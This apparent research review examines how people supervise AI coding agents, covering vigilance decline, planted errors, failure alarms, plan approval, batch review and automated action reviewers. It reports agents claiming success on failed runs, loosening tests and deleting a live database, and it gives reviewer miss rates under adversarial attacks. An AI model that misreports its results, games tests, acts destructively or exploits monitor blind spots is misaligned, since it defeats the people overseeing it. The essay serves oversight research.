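A much larger experiment, with 498 people, did not reproduce the 2011 result. In *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, Helton and Russell (2012) found that people who briefly switched tasks lost as much sensitivity and speed as those who didn't, and the statistical analysis favored no difference between them. Helton and Russell weren't neutral, since they defend the resource theory that the 2011 result challenged. But their study deserves more weight because the original groups averaged only 21 people.

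A brief question from the agent is this kind of interruption. Occasional questions would take almost none of the developer's time, but she shouldn't count on them to keep her attentive to the log, as they would if Ariga and Lleras were right.

### Time limits for baggage screeners

The airport studies described earlier support Europe's 20-minute limit for baggage screeners mainly when screeners are busy. At the detection rates Meuter and Lacherez found, a fresh screener who replaced a busy one after 20 minutes would catch about four more of every 100 threats over the next ten minutes.

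The gain would be smaller most of the time. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, only about 15% of images came at a high pace. If a fresh screener helps only at that pace, screeners would catch about 0.6 more threats per hundred on average, which fits their finding that longer sessions did not lower detection overall. A short session limit may still be worthwhile where a single missed weapon could be catastrophic and screeners can do other useful work between sessions.

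For the developer, a time limit that depends on load makes more sense than a fixed one. She may need a break after ten minutes of dense edits, but half an hour of test output may hardly tire her.

### Caffeine and other stimulants

Drugs act on the watcher's state without changing her hours. Besides the amphetamine and caffeine studies mentioned earlier, researchers have tested modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, on pilots. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which ten pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and felt more alert and confident on 100 mg. In another study, six pilots who twice went 40 hours without sleep reported fewer problems with alertness on 200 mg than on a placebo.

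The drug clearly made exhausted people feel better, but that doesn't show it would help a rested person notice an error in the second hour of a dull watch. Feeling alert is a poor measure of how many errors someone detects. Modafinil and similar drugs can also cause headaches, insomnia and nausea. Coffee is a more reasonable choice for a sleepy developer, but it won't help her recognize an error that looks like ordinary code.

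Al-Shargie and colleagues also cite experiments in which background music raised detection, particularly in more complicated conditions. Supervisors of agent runs could easily try this, but they have to read while they listen, unlike people watching for simple visual signals.

### Is waiting for an agent a rest?

Supervisors can take breaks more easily from reviewing finished code or answering permission requests than from watching a running agent. Finished code doesn't change during the break, and an agent that has asked for permission waits for the answer, but a running agent keeps acting. If the developer takes ten minutes off during the migration, she returns to 40 new actions, so she has to either pause the agent or catch up later.

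Supervising an agent involves a lot of waiting, but Helton and Russell's experiments suggest that this waiting is a poor kind of rest, because the supervisor may not know when it will end. The students in their experiments knew exactly when their breaks would end. Breaks had failed to help in some earlier studies, and Helton and Russell suggest that people who don't know when a break will end may spend it watching for the end, which turns the break into another vigilance task.

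In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found something very similar among people who use agents. They interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, though it felt like wasted time and they mostly couldn't follow the log. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Because the agent could finish, get stuck or ask for something at any moment, people who left still had to keep checking it, so they neither worked properly nor rested.

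A countdown like the one in *Rest is best* would help, but Pu and colleagues couldn't build one. They tried predicting the length of each wait with a language model, but the predictions were too inaccurate and usually overestimated the wait.

Instead, they built Sidecar, a chat panel that sits beside the agent's own. It lists ideas worth exploring and decisions the agent has made that the user never specified. The user can also ask it questions without disturbing the agent. Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web applications. Median waits were similar in the two conditions, at 72 and 76 seconds.

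| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| How fragmented attention felt (median, out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Sidecar kept people on the agent's tab, but they weren't necessarily watching the agent. Time on the tab included time spent reading the Sidecar panel, and many participants said they paid more attention to the panel than to the code. One participant without Sidecar stayed on the tab while using a phone.

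Six participants said Sidecar helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realized partway through that the agent was building the wrong game and stepped in. This is promising, because with the ordinary interface the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. But the study gives no hit rate, because nobody planted errors or counted the ones people missed. Participants worked for about 15 minutes in each condition, and five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

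Sidecar is also the opposite of a break, because it fills the wait with more thinking about the same project. Helton and Russell would expect that kind of overlap to prevent recovery. The doubled rating for mental demand is consistent with this, though some of the increase may have come from learning a new tool. The extra engagement may well be worthwhile in a short session, but over an afternoon it might leave the developer more tired by the last run, even if better informed about each one.

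### Fatigue from several agents

A developer who runs several agents loses even the poor rest that waiting provides, because she uses each wait to check on another agent. If she runs four agents and each needs her once every ten minutes, one of them interrupts her every two and a half minutes on average. Each time, she has to remember which job she is looking at and what she had asked for.

Four participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment described working with several agents at once, and one spoke of "skipping between conversations". Another said "your vigilance is everywhere" when describing the need to keep checking on an agent while doing something else. These remarks make fatigue plausible but don't measure it, and the experiment gave each person only one main agent at a time.

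Interruptions may also hurt performance more once a person is tired. *Fatigue-Related Effects in the Process of Task Interruption on Working Memory* reports a memory experiment in which performance fell more after interruptions when people were already fatigued. If supervising agents works the same way, a person could manage a fourth agent at ten in the morning but not at four in the afternoon, and a limit based only on the number of agents would not account for this.

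### Handing over a half-finished run

In 2026, some researchers proposed rotations and enforced breaks for people who oversee agents. Rotation would bring in a rested supervisor, but that person would know nothing about the run.

Suppose a colleague takes over after an hour, when the agent has taken 240 actions. Reading them at five seconds each takes her 20 minutes, and the agent takes another 80 actions in that time unless somebody pauses it. She could read the agent's own summary instead, but that is the weakest evidence of what it did.

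Even with a careful handover, both people could miss the midnight error. If it comes from two edits that each look harmless, one at minute 50 and the other at minute 80, the developer sees only the first and her colleague sees only the second. One person who saw both might connect them, even when tired.

Besides being rested, the colleague hasn't just watched the agent do well for an hour, so she may be quicker to doubt it, unless she has already learned to trust agents from her own experience. Handing over when the agent has finished a distinct part of the job would keep some of this advantage with fewer drawbacks, since she could test that part herself before the next one starts.

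### A second watcher

Two people could also watch at the same time. If each catches 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

This is a large improvement, but only if the two people's misses are unrelated. Suppose half the errors are obvious, so that each person catches 95% of them, and half are subtle, so that each catches 25%. Each person still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 72%, because both tend to miss the subtle ones. A second watcher also adds false alarms if either person can stop the agent.

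Two people who start a watch together can also miss the same events because their detection declines at the same time. Opposite reading orders made no difference in the mammography trial, where detection barely declined, but staggering the start times would be a sensible precaution for a long watch of a fast agent.

People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a result, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In the migration, each developer might assume that the other is reading the log. But if their misses are unrelated, two developers together catch fewer errors than one diligent developer only when each one's hit rate drops from 60% to below 37%. If they miss the same errors, a smaller drop is enough. Asking each developer to record a judgment before seeing the other's would make it harder for either to rely on the other.

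The second watcher can be software, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives a rough estimate of how much a person adds to an automated reviewer. The reviewer let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused six of those, so adding the testers would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

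## Do planted errors, feedback and alarms keep people alert?

A developer who can't take breaks or find a second watcher can still change what appears on her screen. Psychologists have tried telling watchers how well they are doing, adding artificial signals, and warning them when a signal is likely. All three have helped in experiments, but they are harder to arrange for someone supervising an agent.

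### Telling watchers how they are doing

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reviews decades of experiments on giving watchers feedback about their performance, which psychologists call *knowledge of results*. Feedback usually improved performance, and in many studies, including Jane Mackworth's, it also reduced or removed the decline over time. In several others it made no difference.

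Feedback might help by giving people information, such as what a signal looks like or whether they are reporting too many. It might also motivate them, because someone is tracking their performance. Mackworth and two other teams tested false feedback, which participants believed but which was unrelated to how well they were doing. It still helped, so accurate information can't explain that benefit.

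Motivation can't easily explain the other findings. In one reaction-time experiment, people who had received feedback still outperformed the others after it stopped. Soldiers who received feedback while training to spot improvised bombs also did better on a later test without it. Both groups had apparently learned something, though performance in both studies still declined during the later test. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* describes earlier work in which constant rewards and punishments raised overall performance but did not stop it from declining.

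Feedback might also make people notice that they are slipping. In one study, asking people to rate their own performance reduced the decline about as much as objective feedback did. Robison and his co-authors tried to test this idea in their third experiment by giving students feedback throughout, only in the first half, or not at all. If feedback taught people to monitor themselves, its benefit should have lasted after the feedback stopped. But feedback had no effect on these students in either half, so the experiment couldn't settle the question.

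The content of the feedback probably matters too. Al-Shargie and colleagues report that people who are told both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate tend to detect many signals with few false alarms. A score based on hits alone would encourage people to report everything.

All this assumes that somebody knows the right answers, and in a real migration nobody does. The developer might learn that she missed the midnight error only when a customer complains about an invoice weeks later. The software can score her while she works only if it plants some errors itself.

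### Artificial signals and planted weapons

The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the psychologist Robert Wilkinson studied artificial signals as an aid to inspection work. Airports do something similar, called *threat image projection*, when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray scans. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they rarely get otherwise, and measures their performance.

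Higher prevalence should make people more willing to report a signal. For a watcher who wants to minimize the total cost of her mistakes, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) · ln[ (1 − p)/p · (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

where p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. As p rises, c falls, so she should report signals on weaker evidence, which raises both her hits and her false alarms.

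Suppose an agent takes 480 actions, five of which are errors, and the developer's d′ is 2.12. She considers a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm. Planting 20 more errors raises the prevalence from about 1% to 5%. If she follows the formula in both cases, and treats planted errors like real ones, she can expect these results:

| | Without planted errors | With 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
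| Hit rate | 63% | 86% |
| Real errors caught, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| False alarms on 475 harmless actions | 17 | 71 |

She catches 1.2 more real errors but raises 54 more false alarms. By her own weights, the extra catches justify only about 23 false alarms, so she is worse off overall. Planted errors make sense only if she was already too reluctant to report errors, or if they also improve her attention. Both seem plausible late in a long watch.

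*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result than the formula predicts. Students searched screens of 12 shapes for a T among lopsided Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens that all contained one, with feedback after each, helped people find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, planted targets raised the hit rate from 69% to 74%.

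False alarms did not increase, but they were already around 1%, too rare to show whether criterion or sensitivity had changed. Eye tracking gave better evidence. With planted targets, the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognize did not change significantly. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from people searching in better places.

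That improvement was limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of them, people got no better at finding the other. Planting targets seemed to direct people's eyes towards similar shapes. People got better at finding the planted target even without feedback, which suggests that they responded mainly to how common it seemed.

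Evidence from airports is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and American performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well the system works now.

### How to plant errors in an agent's work

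Nobody appears to have tested whether planted errors keep people alert while they supervise agents. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, but to measure its testers rather than to help them stay alert. A trial with the migration could include planted errors at each point where the developer might catch one.

| Point of checking | What to plant | How to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A dangerous command in place of the real one | The command exists only on her screen, and the software discards it whatever she answers |
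| Log | An entry in which the agent seems to loosen a test | Only her display shows the entry, so the agent can't act on it |
| Finished code | A known defect, such as a wrong month boundary | She reviews a copy, which the software deletes before the real code can ship |

The experiments with letters are a reason to plant many kinds of error. If every planted error is a deleted folder, the supervisor may get better at spotting deletions but not at checking dates. The team's past agent runs would be a good source of errors, because those errors resemble the ones she is likely to meet. The software should also show some commands that look odd but are safe, so that it can measure how often she raises false alarms.

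How often to plant them is less clear. In Becker's first experiment, one screen in six was planted. The same share would put 96 planted errors into the two-hour migration, and she would spend much of her time dealing with fakes. Four per session, two an hour at unpredictable moments, would be tolerable. But they would raise the prevalence of errors only from 0.6% to 1.4%, which may be too little to change how she watches.

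The supervisor should know in advance that tests will occur, but not when. If she catches a planted error, the software should tell her immediately so she doesn't waste time investigating it. If she misses one, the software should wait a few minutes, then show her the entry and explain what was wrong. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback on missed targets in particular, because a target that nobody notices can't make targets seem more common.

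The estimate of her catch rate would be imprecise for a long time. If she caught 12 of the first 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Detecting a decline would take far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% in the first hour to 50% in the second, the team would need about 90 planted errors for each of the two hours, spread over 45 sessions. Ten developers could complete that many sessions in a week, but the result would describe the group rather than any one developer.

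Even a precise catch rate would apply only to errors like the planted ones. Silent defects are often ones that nobody thought of, so nobody could have planted them. People may also watch more carefully because they expect a test. The rate is more useful for comparisons, such as between the first and second hours or between two log designs, as long as the planted errors are equally hard to catch.

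### Being tested by your own tools

Planted errors make an agent look less reliable than it is. This could be useful, because people in the flight simulation caught more failures when the software's reliability varied. But a developer who sees four fake errors a session might start refusing good commands or stop using the agent.

The greatest danger is that she mistakes a real error for a test and lets it go. Labeling each planted error as soon as she reports it reduces this risk, because a report that gets no label must concern something real. Labeling doesn't help if she decides that a suspicious command is a test and never reports it. The software should therefore plant only errors that would be unsafe to ignore if they were real. Secret tests would be worse, because a developer who discovered one would have reason to doubt everything her tools display.

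Planted errors also give employers a score for each worker. American baggage screeners must take remedial training if their monthly performance on planted threats falls below a set standard, according to Becker and colleagues. A software company could do the same with its developers, but it would have much less data on each one. If it gave each developer ten planted errors a month and expected them to catch at least six, a developer whose true catch rate is 70% would fail by chance in about 15% of months, or almost twice a year.

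A score that affects people's jobs also changes how they work. Developers might report anything that resembles a planted error, or learn to tell planted errors from real ones. Showing each developer's results only to that developer, and giving the employer team averages, would remove much of this pressure. Team averages are also more precise than individual scores.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that companies can use people's interactions with an agent to train later models. The software should keep responses to planted errors out of that training data, because the agent never proposed the planted commands.

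### Warnings that a signal is coming

With planted errors, the developer still has to watch the whole run. *Cueing* reduces how long she has to watch by telling her when to look. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, write that the main effect of reliable cues that a signal is about to appear is to eliminate the vigilance decrement. They cite an experiment in which people watched a simulated air traffic display for planes on a collision course. Cues spare people the effort of watching when nothing is happening, so cueing doesn't depend on people trying harder.

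Cues in real work are rarely perfect. In 2003, Hitchcock, Warm and colleagues varied the reliability of cues on the air traffic task. One group got cues that were always right, two others got cues that were 80% or 40% reliable, and a fourth got none. Detection stayed steady only with perfect cues. It declined in the other three groups, and among those three it was highest at the end with 80% reliable cues and lowest with no cues.

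Imperfect cues therefore helped on that task, but the kind of mistake matters. A false warning makes the watcher check the display needlessly, and after many of them she may start ignoring warnings. A missing warning can be worse if she has stopped looking for signals herself, as people apparently did in the flight simulation when reliable software monitored the gauges.

### An alarm for failing agents

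An agent could in principle provide the cue itself by reporting that it is in trouble, but the agent tested in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) almost never did. It failed 71 of 361 computer tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failed runs (90%). Six of the others ran out of steps and a content filter stopped the last, so no failed run ended with the agent declaring failure.

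Signs of trouble often appeared earlier in the log. Phrases such as "going in circles" or "different approach" appeared in 83% of failed runs, and averaged 25.6 uses per run across all failures. They also appeared in 45% of successful runs, but averaged only 3.5 uses there.

CURA is a separate program that watches for such signs. At each step it combines six measurements, including the rate of these phrases, the amount of text the agent generates, and how unusual the next screen looks, into a suspicion score S. It then updates a running total:

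W(now) = max(0, W(before) + S − 0.5)

A series of odd steps raises the total, and ordinary steps gradually lower it towards zero. The alarm sounds when the total crosses a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, so that they could be 95% confident of keeping false alarms within a chosen limit.

| False-alarm budget | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm | Median warning before the run ended |
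|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the pace of the migration, 31 steps would give the developer almost eight minutes to intervene. A much simpler alarm, which sounds when a run has taken too many steps, caught 34% of failures at the 10% budget, compared with 41% for CURA on runs it hadn't been calibrated on. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues already apply a similar rule, becoming suspicious when a run is unusually long.

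The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% budget, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none on document or media-player tasks. The failures it missed were mostly quick, and the agent repeated little before confidently claiming success. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan that was wrong from the start. The midnight error could happen in the same way, as two routine edits with no sign of difficulty.

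The guarantee also covers only false alarms, and only for runs like those used to set the threshold. When the researchers used a stronger model for planning without resetting the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. A developer who upgrades her agent would need to recalibrate the alarm.

Nobody has tested CURA with people. In the experiment, another model stepped in when the alarm sounded. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks. The alarm sounded in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They estimate that about 13 successes could have come from rerunning the tasks without intervention. Intervening after false alarms also carried a risk. The researchers reran 46 successful tasks that had set off the alarm at the 20% budget, this time allowing the second model to intervene, and eight failed.

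The developer would also have to decide how much to trust the alarm. At the 10% budget, it sounded in about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so about 61% of alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed, the same alarm would be correct about a quarter of the time. As agents improved, a larger share of alarms would therefore be false, and the developer might begin to dismiss them.

The lack of an alarm is also only weak evidence that a run succeeded. Of the 312 runs without an alarm, 41 (13%) failed, compared with 20% of all runs. Suppose the developer would notice half of all failures on her own. With the alarm, she would catch 71% if she responds correctly every time it goes off and stays equally careful when it doesn't. If she stops checking and waits for the alarm, she would catch only 42%, less than the 50% she would catch without it.

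## Can agent work be arranged so that nobody has to watch continuously?

Even with breaks, planted errors and alarms, the developer has to watch a log for two hours. She could instead arrange the migration so that she steps in only at certain points, such as to approve a plan or review a finished part of the code, while software checks the routine actions in between. Her attention would have less time to decline, but people can make mistakes in short decisions too.

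### Approving a plan instead of each command

Before the migration starts, the agent could list the steps it intends to take, and the developer could approve or change the list. One decision would then replace dozens of permission prompts. In the Anthropic figures, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that people read the plans.

But people who object often may still fail to recognize a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday jobs, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent's plans were sound for three jobs and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

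On average, 13% of the people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones, and the same share distrusted the sound ones. Equal hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about zero, so these people apparently couldn't tell the two apart. Some of their trust was reasonable, because one of the flawed plans still led to the right result more than 70% of the time. But at least 80% of them also trusted the plan for a currency exchange, which never worked unless somebody edited it.

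Editing raised the success rate of the currency exchange to only 10–13%, and it made the sound plans slightly worse on average. The participants were paid online workers using imaginary money, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early model. A developer reviewing a plan for her own code may do better.

An agent can also carry out a good plan badly. The researchers gave the plan for a trip to Japan top marks, but without help the agent carried it out correctly only 6% of the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. The midnight error is an example, because "Replace the old date functions" is a sensible step, and it doesn't show that the agent will later get the end of the month wrong.

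Approving a plan is therefore most useful for catching a misunderstanding about the goal. It would be more useful if the software also alerted the developer when the agent departed from the approved plan. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends a shift in this direction, from approving single actions to overseeing changes in the terms on which the user delegated the job. For example, the agent might ask before touching a folder outside the billing code.

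### Asking only before actions that can't be undone

If Anthropic's estimate for agents in general holds here, only about four of the migration's actions are irreversible. The software could ask the developer about those four and let the rest go ahead. If one of them is the deletion of the configuration folder, one in four prompts would be dangerous, compared with one in sixty in the earlier example. The developer would have less chance to form a habit of approving and more reason to read each prompt.

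The software has to recognize an irreversible action before it happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an agent that asks only after it has acted is notifying the user without giving them control. Recognizing an irreversible action can be hard, because the same delete command can be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on what came before it. An agent might read a customer list for a good reason, and an hour later post a summary of its work on a public site. Neither step looks alarming alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem for approval, because the information a user needs may not be in the action she is judging. It also cites work showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software executes.

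It may be easier to reduce the number of irreversible actions than to judge them well. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged work whenever the task allows. The developer could have the agent work on a copy of the billing code that can't send real invoices. A deleted folder would go into a recycle bin, and she could use the version history to undo the change that loosened the test. The midnight error would not harm customers unless she released the code.

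This protection depends on keeping the agent inside the copy. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

Some jobs eventually require a step that can't be undone, such as sending an email or buying a ticket. If the agent works in drafts, that risk moves to one point at the end, when a person has to review the drafts well and decide whether to release everything.

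### Reviewing finished batches

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes *batch review*, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. The developer could divide her 200 files into ten batches of 20 and review each at her own pace. She should group the files by subject, not by when the agent edited them, so that the two edits that caused the midnight error fall into the same batch.

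People still miss many errors in finished work. In the last of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people each judged eight answers from a computer-use agent, half of them wrong. They saw some answers with an ordinary log and others with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each format. Accuracy rose from 73% with the log to 77% with the new display only because false alarms fell from two to none. The new display helped people find errors faster but left them more confident when they missed one.

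Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In the first of the three studies, one person read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Many participants in the last study checked answers by doing the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life. Their hit rate of 54% may therefore be higher than it would be at work.

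Another model could point the reviewer to the parts of a run that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test for monitors that search a long run for important choices the agent never mentioned, such as an assumption it made because the instructions were incomplete. The monitor also has to locate the evidence so that a person can check it. For the migration, a useful monitor would report that the agent had assumed a time zone and link to the edit. The test scores only the monitors, so it doesn't show whether people who use them catch more errors.

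### How often should somebody check?

Checking agent work in small batches interrupts the developer often, while checking it in large ones lets an early mistake spoil a lot of later work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the best compromise.

They first watched eight people use agents. When a result was wrong, people usually noticed the problem, searched the history for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers' model uses the time each stage takes and the chance that the agent gets each action right to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

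In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 actions. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The reduction was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came midway. When the mistake came late, using the checkpoints was slightly slower than checking once at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

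Every task in this comparison contained a mistake, so the saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller. The success rates in the model imply that about a third of runs would be free of mistakes, and in those runs extra checks only take time. The model also assumes that people who check always notice when something is wrong, but in the first study they failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. And it counts only time, so an hour lost to a wrong shopping list counts the same as an hour in which customers receive wrong invoices.

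A simpler model can include missed errors and the harm they do. The one below uses invented figures for illustration and loosely resembles the models engineers use to schedule railway track inspections.

Suppose errors occur at random, at a rate of λ per hour, and each costs c dollars an hour until somebody finds it. Each check costs k dollars of the developer's time and catches any given error with probability p. If she checks every T hours, an error waits T/2 on average for the first check. Each check that misses it adds another T, and on average 1/p − 1 checks miss it. The average error therefore lasts T(1/p − ½) hours, and the total cost per hour is

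k/T + λcT(1/p − ½)

Longer intervals reduce the cost of checking but increase the cost of errors. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T* = √( k / (λc(1/p − ½)) )

If a check costs $10, an error occurs once every five hours (λ = 0.2) and an undetected error costs $100 an hour, the supervisor should check every 60 minutes if each check catches every error, and about every 35 minutes if each catches half. The exact interval matters little, since with perfect checks, checking twice or half as often raises the total cost from $20 to $25 an hour. At the migration's error rate of three in two hours, the best interval would be 22 minutes with perfect checks and 13 minutes with checks that catch half the errors.

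The formula fails if checking more often makes each check worse. Suppose the developer checks hourly and catches half the errors. She follows the formula and starts checking every 35 minutes, but she gets bored with the extra checks, begins to skim, and catches only 30%.

| Interval | Errors caught per check | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 50% | $40 |
| 35 minutes | 50% | $35 |
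| 35 minutes | 30% | $50 |

She would have done better to keep checking hourly. Putting the new catch rate into the formula would give an interval of 25 minutes, which might make her skim even more.

The formula also fails for irreversible harm, because all the damage happens at once and finding the error sooner doesn't reduce it. Checking at intervals, however short, can't replace a prompt before the agent deletes the only copy of a folder. Silent defects are also a problem, because the formula treats every check as a new chance to catch an error, but a developer who reads past the midnight error once will probably read past it again.

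### Letting software review each action

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and long sessions didn't make it worse.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

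This comparison can't show that the reviewer caused the difference. Users weren't randomly assigned to one kind of approval, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If sessions with the automated reviewer were flagged three times as often, perhaps because they ran longer, serious harm would be slightly more common in those sessions overall.

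Outside testing gives a better idea of what the reviewer misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to improve the reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved reviewer also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so it had not just learned the examples Anthropic had seen. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the reviewer, so 7% isn't an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

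Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test, in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer switched on. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewer, so the test provides little evidence about the reviewer's effect.

The reviewer also looks specifically for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In the migration, it might well stop the agent from deleting the configuration folder. But it would be unlikely to block the loosened test or the midnight error, because both are ordinary edits to files the agent is supposed to change.

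Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't replace people in these decisions. Users' instructions are often vague, which makes them a poor standard for reviewing the agent's actions. The reviewing model may also lack facts that only the user knows, such as which folder has no backup. And an attacker who can manipulate the agent through text on a web page may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the same way. A rule that lets the agent read only one folder avoids these problems, because ordinary software can enforce it exactly.

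They also relied on industry practice. In April 2026 they examined 21 agent products and concluded that none let a model alone decide whether an action was safe. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as the agent worked. The argument from industry practice has weakened since August, when Anthropic began making its reviewer the default in Claude Code. On October 22 the company announced that the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

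The other objections still apply, but they don't show that people do better than software. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users who face many prompts as "OK-button machines". They favor having software filter out the clear cases and people decide the rest. Claude Code does this to a limited extent, since it returns to manual approval after Anthropic's reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A prompt that follows three blocks deserves more attention than one about running the tests. But if the reviewer wrongly allows an action, nobody gets a prompt. Models that review agents' work also miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts.

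Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if such reviews are rare and the reviewer understands the system. The testers' results suggest that someone who had just approved 50 routine commands would be a much less effective reviewer.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

A developer who approves plans, reviews batches and leaves the rest to software avoids a long watch, but she also writes less code, which may make her worse at overseeing the agent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that relying on agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, which include critical judgment, knowledge of the subject and awareness of what the agent is doing.

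This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents. It differs from a vigilance decrement because rest can restore a tired watcher's attention within half an hour, but not a skill that has faded over a year.

Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approvals to evaluate or train their systems. A tired overseer may approve anything that reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, they will train agents to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely.

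The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It comes from studies of students, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, and workers' own reports. None of these measured whether the hit rate of people who oversee agents fell over months. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people fixed, but the study was small and wasn't designed to detect skill loss.

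The paper sorts its remedies into six categories:

| Category | Examples | Evidence from people overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view before seeing the agent's; answering "what would change your mind?" | None known |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; batch review; automated checks | Some, on the timing of checks, the layout of logs and automated review |
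| Behavioral monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreement; planted errors | Planted errors have measured attention but not improved it |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in noticing your own lapses | None known |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation; shifts | None known |
| Role design | Overseers who know the subject and don't gain from approving | None known |

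Most of these proposals come from research on other kinds of automation and decision support, and a few are new. Regular work without AI addresses skill loss most directly. The developer could migrate every tenth file herself, which would also show her what mistakes are easy to make. Recording her own view first would suit a plan or a risky command, but doing it 480 times would be impractical. The paper also warns that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and that employers could use the monitoring for surveillance.

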